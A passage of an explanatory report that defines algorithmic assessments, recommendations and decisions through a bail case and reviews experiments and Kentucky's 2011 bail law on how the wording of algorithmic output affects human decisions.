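# Labeling algorithmic output as a recommendation, an assessment or a decision

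## Assessment, recommendation and decision: what the three words mean

Courts, hospitals, banks and welfare offices use algorithms to help make decisions about individual people. Some are checklists that add up points, and others are machine-learning models with hundreds of inputs. A person usually makes the final choice, but systems differ in what they show that person. One doctor sees the probability that a mole is cancerous, while another sees a suggested treatment. In some systems, the outcome takes effect before anyone has looked at the case.

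Officials and vendors describe algorithmic outputs as assessments, recommendations or decisions, often without choosing the word carefully. The distinction matters because people may respond differently to a forecast alone than to advice based on it, and because a number of laws apply to a tool only if it plays a certain role. Researchers and lawyers need fixed meanings for the three words to study either effect, and a single bail case is enough to define them.

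### One bail case, three outputs

Suppose police in an American city arrest a man for shoplifting, and a judge must set the terms of his release before trial. The judge may require money bail, a sum the man must post to leave jail, or release him without it. The economist Alex Albright (2025) writes in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that the legal aim is to set the lowest bail that will ensure the defendant appears in court and the public stays safe, and that judges decide in minutes.

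The court's software runs the same calculation on the man's record in three versions of the case. In the first, the judge's screen shows "20% chance of missing court or rearrest". In the second, it shows only "release recommended". In the third, the software sends a release order straight to the jail, and the judge hears about it later, if at all.

The 20% figure is an *assessment*, an output that describes how things are or will probably be, without naming an action. "Release recommended" is a *recommendation*, an output that names an action for a person who may choose otherwise. The release order is a *decision*, the act that settles what will be done in the case. A person or a machine can make a decision. If the judge reads the recommendation but sets money bail, that ruling is both a decision and an *override*, a choice that departs from the tool's recommendation.

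The philosopher John Searle classified utterances by their purpose in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*. Three of his five classes match the roles above. Assertives (which the paper calls "representatives") commit the speaker to something being true. Directives are attempts to get the hearer to do something, from a mild suggestion to a fierce insistence. Declarations make something so by announcing it, as "you're fired" ends a job.

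Assertives and directives differ in whether the words or the world should change when the two don't match. Searle borrows an example from Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man shops from a list his wife gave him while a detective follows and writes down what he takes. If both lists say "bacon" but the man bought pork chops, the detective can correct his list, which works like an assertive, by changing the word, while the shopper has to change what he bought because his list works like a directive.

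The 20% figure works like the detective's list. If a third of the defendants with this man's profile go on to miss court or face a new arrest, the figure was wrong and somebody should change it. The man's own conduct can't show that the figure was wrong, since a 20% forecast allows for either result. "Release recommended" works like the shopper's list. If the judge sets money bail, the ruling differs from the recommendation, but that doesn't mean anything on the screen was false.

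Searle points out that nearly all declarations depend on an institution, such as a church or a legal system, and on the speaker holding the right position in it. The text "release" frees a defendant only if the court's rules give it that effect, so nobody can identify a decision from its wording alone. The speaker's status also matters for directives. If a general asks a private to clean the room, the request is probably an order, but the same request from the private to the general is a suggestion at most. "Release recommended" could likewise mean something different coming from a state legislature than from a vendor whose software is on a free trial.

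Searle's scheme doesn't fit perfectly. He also ties assertives to a belief and directives to a want, and a bail tool presumably has neither. Those belong to the people who built the tool or wrote the rules for it. A single act can also fall into two classes. Searle's example is promulgating a law, which makes the text law and directs people to follow it. A release order likewise changes the man's legal position and directs the jailer to free him.

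The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which explain a term in the EU's AI Act, make similar distinctions. They define a prediction as an estimate of an unknown value from known ones, and a recommendation as a suggestion for a specific action, product or service. Their example of a recommendation is a recruitment system proposing a candidate for humans to evaluate. If such recommendations "are automatically applied, they become decisions". But the guidelines reserve "decision" for the output of a fully automated process, which leaves no word for the judge's ruling. A broader sense that includes the ruling is more useful here, because most of the research is about what the judge does.

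### How the same 20% becomes "release" or "detain"

Albright calls a recommendation the result of "a normative mapping from predictions to actions". The *mapping rule* turns the predicted probability into advice, usually by applying a cut-off to a score. For the bail case, the rule takes only a few lines to derive.

Let *p* be the probability that the man misses court or faces a new arrest after release. Let *M* be the cost of that misconduct and *D* the cost of detaining him. Assume that detention prevents the misconduct completely and that a release costs nothing if it goes well. Detention then costs *D* for certain, while release costs *M* with probability *p*, or *pM* on average. Release is cheaper when

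*pM* < *D*, which is the same as *p* < *D/M*.

If the forecast is a 20% chance of misconduct and misconduct does 100 units of harm, releasing the man does 20 units of harm on average. If detention does 25 units of harm, *D/M* is 0.25, release is less harmful, and the tool should print "release". If detention does 15 units, *D/M* is 0.15, detention is less harmful, and the tool should print "detain" even though the forecast is the same.

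A person whose *D/M* is 0.25 would accept at most four detentions to prevent one case of misconduct. At 0.15, the limit is between six and seven. Two counties with different ratios could buy the same software, agree that its forecasts are accurate, and still issue opposite recommendations for the same man. More data on rearrests would not settle their disagreement, but they could still argue about it because *D* and *M* stand for real harms. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, lists some of what goes into *D*: lost jobs, trauma for the defendant's family, and a higher chance of conviction, since people in jail are more likely to plead guilty. *M* is at least as hard to determine, because it covers both a forgotten hearing and a violent crime.

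It also matters who bears the losses. In Albright's own model, the judge chooses between money bail and release without it. Money bail leads to detention with probability *q*, because some defendants pay. Albright assumes that judges care only about losses to their reputation, and that nobody blames a judge who set money bail if the defendant pays, goes home and gets into trouble. The judge's expected loss is therefore *qD* from money bail and *pM* from release, so the judge sets money bail when *D/M* is below *p/q*. If money bail always led to detention, *q* would be 1 and this would be the same as the simple rule.

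If half of defendants pay, *q* is 0.5, and *p/q* for the man with the 20% risk is 0.4. A judge whose *D/M* is 0.25 would have released him under the simple rule but now sets money bail. A legislature with the same *D/M* would still want him released. It has to count misconduct by people who paid, and if paying doesn't change their behavior, *q* drops out of the comparison and the cut-off stays at *D/M*. A recommendation can therefore give a cut-off that suits the legislature to a judge who has private reasons to prefer a different one.

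Kentucky's pretrial officers, for example, began scoring defendants in March 2011 on twelve yes-or-no questions, which McKay reproduces. A new charge while another case was pending added 7 points, the lack of a verified local address added 2, and prior misdemeanor convictions added 2. With the other questions, the maximum score was 24. Scores of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. In June 2011 a state law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk, which put the cut-off at 14.

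Albright reports that about 90% of cases fell below that line, although judges had been releasing defendants without money bail in only 32% of cases. A cut-off of 4 would have matched what the judges were already doing, and a cut-off of 2 would have recommended money bail more often than they had been setting it. A defendant with a pending case, no verified address and a misdemeanor conviction scores 11. The rule Kentucky chose recommends leniency for this person, but a cut-off of 4 or 2 would not, even though the score is the same.

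The judges heard only the level, not the points. Albright notes that such levels rank people by risk without giving anyone a probability, so "moderate" is riskier than "low" by an unknown amount. A judge who has thought hard about *D/M* can compare it with 20% but not with "moderate".

### Four things that change together

When a court replaces a score with a recommendation, it usually changes several things at once, and a study of the switch can easily credit the result to the wrong one. Four of them need separating. In the bail case each can change while the rest stay put:

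| What changes | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Information conveyed | The judge sees the man's record | The judge sees the record and the 20% forecast |
| Wording | "20% chance of missing court or rearrest" | "80% chance of attending court with no new arrest" |
| Mapping rule | The tool recommends release below 25% | The tool recommends release below 15% |
| Override rule | The judge may depart from the output without comment | The judge must give a written reason and get a supervisor's approval |

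The *override rule* is what an organization requires of someone who departs from the output. It is easy to overlook because it isn't shown on the screen. In Kentucky, a judge who departed from the recommendation only had to say a few words, such as "flight risk", to the officer on the phone.

The effect of a recommendation is especially hard to separate from the effect of the information it conveys. A judge who has no forecast but knows that the cut-off is 25% learns from "release recommended" that the defendant's risk is under 25%. If the judge then releases him, that information alone may have been the reason. A cleaner test gives the recommendation to people who already have the assessment. Kentucky came close to such a test, since its scoring stayed the same when recommendations were introduced. But the 2011 law also made the risk level a compulsory part of the phone call, when it had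 been optional, so for some judges the information changed as well. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) changed its tool's predictions and its release recommendations at the same time, and Albright concludes that nobody can separate the two effects in that setting.

Economists have modeled the override rule too. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) assume that a recommendation may change what people want as well as what they believe, for instance because departing from it triggers an audit. In their model, this makes decision-makers follow the advice more than they should. They also show that, under certain conditions, when departing from one of the recommendations becomes more burdensome, the designer should issue that recommendation less often. Under those conditions, a court that tightens its override rule should also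 adjust its cut-off.

### Hard cases

"High risk" is grammatically an assessment, but somebody had to decide where "high" begins. One way to classify the label is to ask what would lead officials to move that boundary. If they would move it only when the forecasts changed, the label is a coarse assessment. If they would also move it because jail had become more expensive, or because they worried less about missed hearings, then the label already reflects *D/M* and works as an implicit recommendation to detain. Kentucky's 2011 law attached no recommendation to the high level, so on paper the label remained an assessment.

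People may hear an assessment as advice. Searle observes that "warn" can mean telling someone that something is so, telling them to do something about it, or both. Albright quotes a school therapist on the difficulty of going against a tool that has marked someone as high risk: "you're just going to let them go?" Albright offers the remark as evidence about departing from recommendations, but marking someone as high risk is an assessment, at least in its wording.

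The same ranking can be a recommendation about some applicants and a decision about others. Suppose a recruiter has 200 applicants, and software orders them by predicted job performance. The order alone is an assessment. If the software marks the top ten "interview", that is a recommendation about those ten. If the recruiter never opens the other 190 files, the ranking is in effect a decision about those applicants, whatever the vendor calls it.

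Whether a flag is an assessment, a recommendation or a decision depends on which action is being considered. Zeiser (2024), in *Owning Decisions*, gives the example of a medical model that classifies a mole as "potentially cancerous". A doctor who accepts this could remove the mole, monitor it or leave it alone, so the output is an assessment with respect to treatment. But a flag is usually meant to get somebody to look, and with respect to looking it is a recommendation. A fraud flag that also freezes a benefit payment is a decision about the payment, even if nobody has yet determined whether there was fraud.

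A preselected option can be a recommendation or a decision, even though it states no fact and gives no advice in words. Suppose a judge's form opens with "release" already ticked. If the judge must sign the form and may change the tick, it is a recommendation, because it names an action the judge can reject. If the system submits the form at five o'clock unless someone objects, the tick is a decision that can be vetoed, though the screen could look identical.

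Zeiser also reports on a neural network that Yang and colleagues trained on past treatment choices for breast cancer patients. For each new patient, it estimates how likely clinicians are to choose each therapy. These estimates are assessments, and a survey of clinicians could prove them wrong. Yet Yang and colleagues write that physicians can read the probabilities as "recommendation scores". A physician who does so treats a prediction of what most doctors would do as advice on what to do, and nothing in the output marks that change.

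In several of these cases the answer depends on what the organization does with the output and how the reader understands it, so a *role label*, the word or phrase that tells users what part an output plays, such as "advisory" or "for information only", can be wrong. Searle gives the example of a baseball umpire whose call of "You're out" is both a factual claim and a decision. A replay might prove the claim false, but for the purposes of baseball the runner is out regardless. A risk category can also be both when a regulation attaches automatic consequences to it.

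### From no algorithm to a binding rule

Albright arranges the possible systems along a line with four steps, from least to most reliant on algorithms:

1. Humans decide with no algorithmic information.
2. Humans decide after seeing algorithmic predictions.
3. Humans decide after seeing predictions and recommendations.
4. Algorithm-based rules dictate the outcome.

The line is useful for sorting research by which steps it compares. Kleinberg and colleagues compared human decisions made without an algorithm to decisions made by one when they estimated that handing bail decisions to a predictive algorithm could cut jail populations by 42% with no change in crime. Most field studies compare unaided human decisions with decisions informed by an assessment or a recommendation, and many don't separate those two. Albright's own study does compare them, and the recommendation had an effect of its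 own on bail decisions. A legal definition can blur the steps as well. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill in the US Congress, covers any computational process that "makes a decision or facilitates human decision making", which includes assessments, recommendations and decisions.

A single line has no place for a recommendation without a prediction, as in the second version of the bail case. The third step also covers a wide range of systems. One that accepts "flight risk" over the phone is close to the second step, and one that requires a supervisor's signature for each departure may be close to the fourth. Searle raised a similar objection to the word "force", which he said suggests a single scale for utterances when there are really several that cross.

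Engineers had been building scales of this kind for decades. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) lists ten levels, from a human who does everything to a machine that acts alone. At some levels in between, the computer offers options, and at others it carries out its own choice unless the human vetoes it. Later researchers divided the work into four stages: acquiring information, analyzing it, recommending a decision and carrying it out. Assessments belong to the second stage and recommendations to the third. *Algorithms in the court* applies the stages to judging and uses a survey to measure how fair people think the process is with more or less automation at each stage.

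The combined measure is called "degree of automation" and is still in use. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* restates the main finding about it, the "lumberjack effect" (the higher the trees, the harder they fall). As the degree rises, workload drops and routine performance improves, but people lose track of the situation and do worse when the automation fails and they have to take over.

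*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces scales of automation from Sheridan and Verplank through the levels of driving automation to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks for a user. It adopts the five levels that Feng and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, named for the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. At the approver level, the agent turns to the user only when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs permission, and Feng and colleagues list "meaningless approvals" among the problems to solve at that level. All of these scales measure how much the machine does, so two bail tools with cut-offs of 25% and 15% would be at the same level on any of them, even though they make opposite recommendations about the shoplifter.

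### Deference, authority and responsibility

*Deference* is the extent to which an output moves a person's choice toward it. A judge who would have released the man anyway has not deferred to "release recommended", even though the decision matches it. *Authority* is an output's power to give people a reason to comply whatever they think of the case, and *perceived authority* is the belief that it has this power. A judge who treats the 20% as evidence can defer to it without granting it any authority. A judge who thinks release unwise but orders it because the legislature's recommendation seems to settle the matter is deferring to perceived authority.

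Zeiser, drawing on the philosophers Gary Watson and David Shoemaker, distinguishes three senses of "responsibility". *Decision ownership*, which philosophers call attributability, is the degree to which a decision expresses the value judgments of the person who formally makes it. *Answerability* is being able to explain and justify the decision to others. *Accountability* is being open to blame, sanction or legal liability for it.

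One person often bears all three kinds of responsibility, but it is possible to bear one without another. Zeiser mentions the manager who takes the blame for an employee's decision, and the user of an opaque system who cannot explain a choice but still deserves blame for making it so carelessly. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* describes a similar case, in which a panel finds a hiring executive "responsible" for turning down an applicant because of her ethnicity. The meaning of that finding depends on which kind of responsibility the panel had in mind.

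## Experiments that change how the output is worded

When a court or hospital replaces a score with a recommendation, the wording is the easiest thing to change because nobody has to retrain the model or rewrite the rules. An experimenter can also isolate the effect of the wording, at least in principle, by giving two groups the same cases and the same model and changing only the sentence on the screen.

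### "You should call for police help"

Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, tested the effect of wording on 438 clinicians from American and Canadian hospitals and 516 people without medical training. Each participant read summaries of eight calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or the police. The researchers told participants to choose the police only if the man might turn violent. They assigned his race and religion at random, so the same story could be about a white man or an African-American man, and the summary either made clear that he was Muslim or didn't mention religion.

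The clinicians and the non-experts were each divided into five groups, with 79 to 102 people in each clinician group and 94 to 114 in each non-expert group. One group of each decided without help. The others saw the output of GPT-2, an early language model that the researchers had trained further to produce a biased and an unbiased version. The biased version suggested calling the police much more often when the man was African-American or Muslim, while the unbiased version suggested it equally often regardless of his race or religion. Each group saw one version's output, worded either as a recommendation ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or as an assessment ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence").

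The results are odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means that a man's race or religion made no difference to whether participants called the police on him. If clinicians would send the police to 40 out of 100 white men, a ratio of 1.54 implies that they would send the police to about 51 out of 100 African-American men in the same situation.

| Odds ratio for calling the police | No AI | Biased recommendations | Biased flags |
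|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians: African-American man (compared with white) | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
| Clinicians: Muslim man (compared with religion not mentioned) | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
| Non-experts: African-American man | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Non-experts: Muslim man | 0.73 | 1.72 | 0.83 |

Only the four figures for biased recommendations differ significantly from 1. Participants showed no significant bias on their own or when the biased model only raised flags, but they took on its bias when it made recommendations. Clinical training gave little protection. Adam and colleagues warn that they stated race and religion openly in the text, and that a subtler cue, such as a name or an accent, might have brought out prejudices that participants already had.

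The difference between the wordings is less certain than it looks in the table. The researchers analyzed each group separately, and finding a significant result in one group but not in another doesn't establish that the two differ. A rough comparison using the published confidence intervals suggests that, among clinicians, the gap between recommendations and flags is larger than chance would readily produce for Muslim men (1.49 against 0.79), but could easily be due to chance for African-American men (1.54 against 1.12).

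The flags also had a drawback, because people followed even the unbiased model less. Adam and colleagues measured adherence as the factor by which the odds of calling the police changed when the model suggested it. With the unbiased model, clinicians' adherence was 2.74 under recommendations and 1.57 under flags. Non-experts' adherence fell from 2.87 to 1.18, which is not significantly different from no influence. With the biased model, the drop was steeper, from 2.82 to 0.87 for clinicians and from 3.82 to 0.99 for non-experts.

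The non-experts largely ignored the flags, whichever model produced them. Clinicians may have been more selective, since they still gave some weight to flags from the unbiased model. Adam and colleagues say this may be because the biased model suggested calling the police more often overall, which clinicians may have found unreasonable. A model that treats groups alike can still be wrong about who is violent, and the experiment measured disparities and adherence without correct answers to compare against, so it is hard to say how much the lost adherence matters.

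### What an unflagged call tells the reader

The two wordings also differ in how often participants saw an explicit message. The recommendation groups saw one on every call, including a sentence advising medical help when the model favored it. In those cases, the flag groups saw nothing.

The adherence ratio compares calls where the model suggested the police with calls where it suggested medical help. Suppose that "call for police help" multiplies the odds of calling the police by *k*, and that "call for medical help" divides them by *k*. The ratio under recommendations is then *k* × *k*. It was 2.74 for clinicians using the unbiased model, so *k* is about 1.66. If a flag is exactly as persuasive as "call for police help" and the absence of a flag has no effect, the ratio under flags should be *k*, or about 1.66, and the experiment found 1.57.

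On these assumptions, the missing message could explain all of the clinicians' loss of adherence to the unbiased model, with the softer wording contributing almost nothing. But it can't explain the result for the biased model, where the same calculation predicts a ratio of 1.68 for clinicians. The measured ratio was 0.87, and the upper limit of its confidence interval was 1.33. Something else made clinicians discount the biased model's flags, perhaps the wording or the number of flags.

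These assumptions could be wrong. Some readers probably take the lack of a flag as a sign that the man is safe, which would make them more likely to choose medical help too. If so, the wording must account for more of the drop. A better test would add a group that reads "our model rates this call as low risk of violence" whenever there is no flag.

Another feature of the design had the opposite effect, making the wordings more alike. Participants already knew that they should call the police if the man might be violent. That instruction is a mapping rule, which let them turn a flag into a recommendation. Only the flag groups had to take this step themselves. In a real dispatch center with no such instruction, a flag would leave the choice of action more open than it did here.

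### Status displays and command displays

Long before GPT-2, engineers compared "status displays", which give the operator an assessment, with "command displays", which give a recommendation.

Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, compared status and command displays in aviation. They had 27 pilots fly 20 simulated approaches each, most of them in icing conditions. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed whether the ice was on the wing or the tail, and nine had a command display that gave instructions for responding. Either display helped when its information was accurate, but when the information was inaccurate, pilots did worse than those with no aid. The loss was particularly large with the command display and when the type of icing was unfamiliar.

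The icing task suits this comparison because the two displays carry nearly the same information. A pilot recovers from a wing stall by lowering the nose and from a tail stall by raising it, so for anyone who knows this, "tail ice" already implies the response. The main difference is that a pilot who reads "tail ice" must still work out that the nose should go up. Doing so gives the pilot a moment to notice that the aircraft isn't behaving as it should with ice on the tail, which a pilot who reads the command can skip.

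Still, the status display only partly protected pilots from the aid's errors. When it was wrong, pilots did worse than those who had no aid, while the biased flags in the hotline experiment had no measurable influence. This may be because someone reading a call summary has the whole story and can judge it unaided, but a pilot often can't see the tail. Where people can't check an assessment independently, a wrong assessment may do nearly as much harm as a wrong instruction. With nine pilots in each group, though, the size of any of these effects is very uncertain.

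### Evidence in place of an answer

A system can soften its advice further by leaving out the conclusion. It shows people the reasons for and against each option, and they work out the answer themselves. The computer scientist Tim Miller calls this "evaluative AI" and argues that it should make people less likely to follow wrong advice or reject good advice.

In most tests of the idea, participants answer a factual question, such as whether a house sold for a high price. The researchers call a suggested answer a recommendation, but under this report's definitions it is an assessment, because it names no action. These experiments therefore can't show what happens when the output changes from "20% risk" to "release". They do show how people behave when they get the grounds for a conclusion without the conclusion itself.

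Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommender*, asked 140 online workers to sort short news items into business, entertainment or politics. Unaided, people get about 80% of these right. Each participant gave a first answer, saw the AI's contribution and then gave a final one. The AI played one of three parts:

- As a recommender, it named a category and highlighted the words for and against it.
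- As an analyzer, it highlighted the words for and against every category and marked the two likeliest.
- As a devil's advocate, it argued against whatever the participant had chosen, even when its own prediction agreed.

Half the participants had an AI that was right 90% of the time, half had one that was right 65% of the time, and the researchers told them which. With the better AI, people got the most final answers right when it acted as a recommender. With the worse AI, they got the most right when it acted as an analyzer, but that lead was statistically significant only over the devil's advocate. The AI's role had a clearer effect on the kind of mistake people made. When the worse AI was wrong, people were wrong less often with the analyzer or the devil's advocate than with the recommender.

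The devil's advocate had the opposite weakness, leading people to abandon correct answers, and they didn't want to keep working with it. Neither alternative completely withheld the AI's opinion. When the analyzer marked two of the three categories, it ruled out the third, and the devil's advocate pointed the participant to a specific category to consider instead.

In *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024), 302 participants judged whether each of twelve houses had a low, medium or high price. One group saw the model's answer and the evidence for it. A second group saw the same evidence without being told which answer it supported, and a third saw the evidence for and against all three price bands. The researchers picked the houses so that the model was wrong about six of the twelve.

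When the model was wrong, 73.9% of the answers in the first group matched its error, compared with 53.3% in the group that saw evidence for every band. When the model was right, the first group departed from it 17.8% of the time and the evidence group 24.4%. Overall accuracy improved slightly, with the Brier score falling from 0.29 to 0.27. This score is the average squared gap between the probability a person gives and the actual outcome, so lower is better.

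The group that saw unlabeled evidence did worst at using good advice, departing from correct predictions 41% of the time. Le and colleagues attribute this to the effort of working out what the evidence supported. In a separate set of participants who were asked to explain their answers, those who saw unlabeled evidence mostly relied on their own knowledge of houses.

Deference explains only part of the 53.3%. Nobody in that group saw the model's answer, and people would presumably have made some of the matching errors anyway, though the experiment had no unaided group to measure how many. But evidence can lead people to a wrong answer without stating it. Although the right answer for one house was "high", all the evidence favored "medium" and strong evidence counted against "high". Everyone who saw the full evidence and explained their answer chose "medium".

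A second test of Miller's idea had a less encouraging result. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income, with a bonus of up to £6 for accuracy. One group had no help. Three others saw the model's probability, the evidence for and against, or both, and a fifth could click to see the evidence. The differences in accuracy between the groups were not statistically significant. The model's probability alone gave the best average Brier score (0.173), unaided people scored 0.200, and evidence on request gave the worst score (0.230). People who saw evidence took roughly 52 to 57 seconds per estimate, compared with 41 for the others. Only 63% of those who had to click for the evidence looked at both sides every time.

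These results don't refute those of Le and colleagues. Kornowicz chose the sample size to detect a medium-sized effect, and the improvement in the housing experiment was smaller. Unlike Kornowicz, Le and colleagues also showed the evidence to everyone. Together, the two experiments suggest that evidence without an answer helps modestly at best, and only if people read it.

### Doctors with imperfect advice

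Online workers guessing house prices have little expertise and little at stake. Two recent experiments instead studied doctors making treatment decisions, where a recommendation does name an action.

In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied emergency care for injured children. Their 35 participants, mostly physicians and surgeons, listened to twelve simulated cases under time pressure and decided whether each child needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. Some cases came with no support, some with a display that organized the patient's information as it came in, and the rest with the same display plus a recommendation at the end. A quarter of the recommendations were wrong.

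The odds of a correct decision were 1.80 times as high with information and a recommendation as with no support. With information alone, they were 1.26 times as high, a difference that was not statistically significant. The direct comparison between the two displays was not significant either (odds ratio 1.44, confidence interval 0.96 to 2.14), so the results do not establish that adding the recommendation improved decisions.

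There are other reasons for doubt. A risk prediction appeared with the recommendation, so the doctors got a new assessment and advice at the same time. In about a third of the decisions with a correct recommendation, the participant had answered and moved on before either appeared. A correct recommendation led someone to switch from a wrong answer to the right one only 15 times. Final answers chosen before the recommendation appeared were right 64% of the time, compared with 55% at the same stage with information alone. Part of that gap arises because the early group excludes wrong answers that participants later changed. The advice can't explain the rest, because the doctors hadn't seen it yet.

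*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger, preregistered experiment, meaning that the researchers published their plan before collecting data. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and doctors treat it partly with fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The researchers selected six difficult cases, and a panel of five specialists rated every possible treatment for each. Then 228 critical care physicians chose treatments, with AI advice on all but one of their cases. Each physician saw one of three kinds of advice: a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid.

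The researchers expected the looser formats to protect doctors from bad advice, which was common. Always taking the recommended treatment would have led to an optimal choice only 31.8% of the time, compared with 47.1% for unaided doctors. Yet doctors who saw the single recommendation chose optimally 56.3% of the time, compared with 47.9% for those shown options to consider and 42.9% for those shown options to avoid. Among the three formats, only the difference between the single recommendation and the options to avoid was statistically significant. No format differed significantly from no advice, although the single recommendation came close (*p* = 0.077).

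The doctors who saw the AI's advice chose the exact treatment it recommended 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% for unaided doctors, and there was no significant sign that they did this less when the advice was poor. Many seem to have coped with poor advice by changing part of it, for example by accepting the amount of fluid but making a different choice about vasopressors. When the advice was poor, treatments close to the recommended one were far more likely to be optimal than treatments further away. The AI was often nearly right, and a doctor who treated its advice as a starting point could correct it.

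The looser formats didn't encourage this. Doctors given several options to consider tended to pick one from the list, and some complained that contradictory suggestions came with similar confidence. Doctors given options to avoid sometimes avoided good treatments because the AI had listed them. A few doctors who saw the single recommendation wrote that it made them think harder about the patient, though only five said so.

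All three formats name treatments, so the experiment compares different kinds of recommendation, not a recommendation with an assessment. The formats also convey different amounts of information. The experiment's results are still evidence against the idea that less directive advice always leaves more room for good judgment.

A display of risks can also amount to a recommendation. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, one screen showed clinicians the patient's estimated risk under whichever treatment they selected, and highlighted the risk if it differed significantly from those of the other treatments. Every item on the screen was an assessment, but a doctor whose only aim is to keep the patient alive can go through the treatments and pick the one with the lowest risk of death, which is how the sepsis model chose its recommendation. Adding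 the word "recommended" therefore matters less when the assessments cover more of the available actions.

Research on doctors and current language models has mostly varied whether the doctor or the model gives an opinion first. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark for AI second opinions in medicine, Everett and colleagues ran a randomized trial in which a language model gave its view either before or after the doctor did. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources. These results bear on when to show advice, but the wording of a chatbot's answer, which can range from "consider an infection" to "start antibiotics now", is a separate variable.

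### When softer wording reduces errors

Softer wording usually makes people follow an output less, whether the output is right or wrong. It helps a designer to know how the drop for right outputs compares with the drop for wrong ones, which is fairly simple to work out if people can only accept or reject what the tool suggests.

Let *a* be the share of cases in which the output is right. Suppose that softer wording lowers the rate at which people go along with wrong outputs by *w* percentage points, and the rate at which they go along with right ones by *r* points. If there are only two options, softening prevents errors in proportion to (1 − *a*)*w* and causes errors in proportion to *ar*. It reduces errors overall when

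*a* < *w*/(*w* + *r*).

If people become equally skeptical of right and wrong outputs, *w* equals *r* and the threshold is 50%. Softer wording then helps only if the tool is wrong more often than it is right, and a tool that inaccurate shouldn't be used to choose between two options. For any better tool, softer wording helps only if it makes people more *selective*, so that they reject a larger share of the wrong outputs than of the right ones.

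In the housing experiment by Le and colleagues, showing people evidence instead of the model's answer lowered their agreement with wrong predictions by 20.6 percentage points and with right ones by 6.6. At those rates, hiding the answer should increase correct choices when the model is right less than about 76% of the time. The true threshold is probably lower, since a person who rejects one wrong price band out of three may pick the other wrong one. The model in that experiment was right half the time, well below the threshold, so hiding its answer should help.

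The other experiments are consistent with this pattern, although the tasks differ enough that the agreement may be partly luck. Ma and colleagues used two news classifiers, one right 65% of the time, below the threshold, and one right 90% of the time, above it. Giving the answer was clearly better only with the more accurate classifier. Kornowicz used an income model that would have been right in 15 of 20 cases, almost exactly at the threshold, and the format made no significant difference.

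Sarter and Schroeder drew a stricter conclusion from their icing experiment, that status displays may be preferable unless designers can assume the system is perfectly reliable. This would be too cautious if all errors were equally bad, but it makes more sense where following wrong advice is much worse than neglecting good advice, as it may be for a pilot close to the ground. If following a wrong output does three times as much harm as rejecting a right one, then even wording that makes people equally skeptical of every output reduces total harm as long as the tool is right less than 75% of the time. Time pressure is a reason to recommend an action instead, because a pilot with two seconds to act may not be able to work out a response from a status report.

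Average accuracy can also hide who suffers from the errors. For example, a hotline model might be right about 95% of white callers and 60% of Muslim callers. If flags lead to better decisions than advice only when the model's accuracy is below 76%, changing its advice into flags would improve decisions about the Muslim callers and worsen those about the white callers. If most callers are white, the change could remove a disparity but increase the total number of errors. Deciding whether that is worthwhile requires a judgment about fairness, not just accuracy. Correcting the model, where possible, avoids this trade-off.

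The formula fails when people can do something other than accept or reject the output. The sepsis model was right less than a third of the time, so the formula would clearly favor softer wording, but the doctors did best with the most direct advice. They could keep the half of a recommendation that made sense to them and change the rest. A hotline worker who must send either the police or medical help cannot adjust a recommendation in this way.

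## What happened when courts and agencies added or removed recommendations

Participants in a laboratory experiment know that their choices won't put anyone in jail, so officials with real cases might respond differently. It is hard to randomize what those officials see, but governments sometimes change a tool on a known date. Researchers can treat the change as a natural experiment and compare decisions made before and after it. In 2011 Kentucky added a recommendation to a risk assessment that its judges could already use. In 2017 US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) removed "release" from the recommendations its software could make.

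### Kentucky adds a recommendation

Kentucky judges usually make bail decisions over the phone. After an arrest, a pretrial officer, who works for the courts, interviews the defendant and scores a twelve-question checklist that the state's pretrial agency built by fitting a regression to its own records. The officer calls a judge within 24 hours of booking. In 2019 Albright listened to eight sample calls on the agency's website, in which officers gave the defendant's name, age, risk and charges and quoted from the police report. The defendant isn't on the line, and no prosecutor has reviewed the charges. Kentucky also bans commercial bail bonds, so defendants who can't afford money bail can't turn to a bondsman.

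Kentucky's House Bill 463 took effect on June 8, 2011, after a decade of significant growth in the state's incarcerated population. It added a recommendation to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. High-risk defendants had no recommendation before or after the law. About 90% of cases qualified for the new recommendation, but judges had been releasing defendants without money bail in only 32%, so the legislature wanted a big change. Judges could still reject the recommendation by saying a few words to the pretrial officer.

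If recommendations work only by conveying information, this one should have had no effect on a judge who was already hearing the risk level.

Albright tested this on about 131,000 first bail decisions, though the main regression lists 142,466. District judges made these decisions between March 18, 2011, when the scoring last changed, and June 30, 2013, just before Kentucky switched to another tool. The records hold only the three risk levels, so Albright recalculated each defendant's points from the underlying answers. The bill also required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanors. That would have changed the mix of defendants reaching the judges, so Albright dropped the affected offenses.

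### Two ways to measure the change

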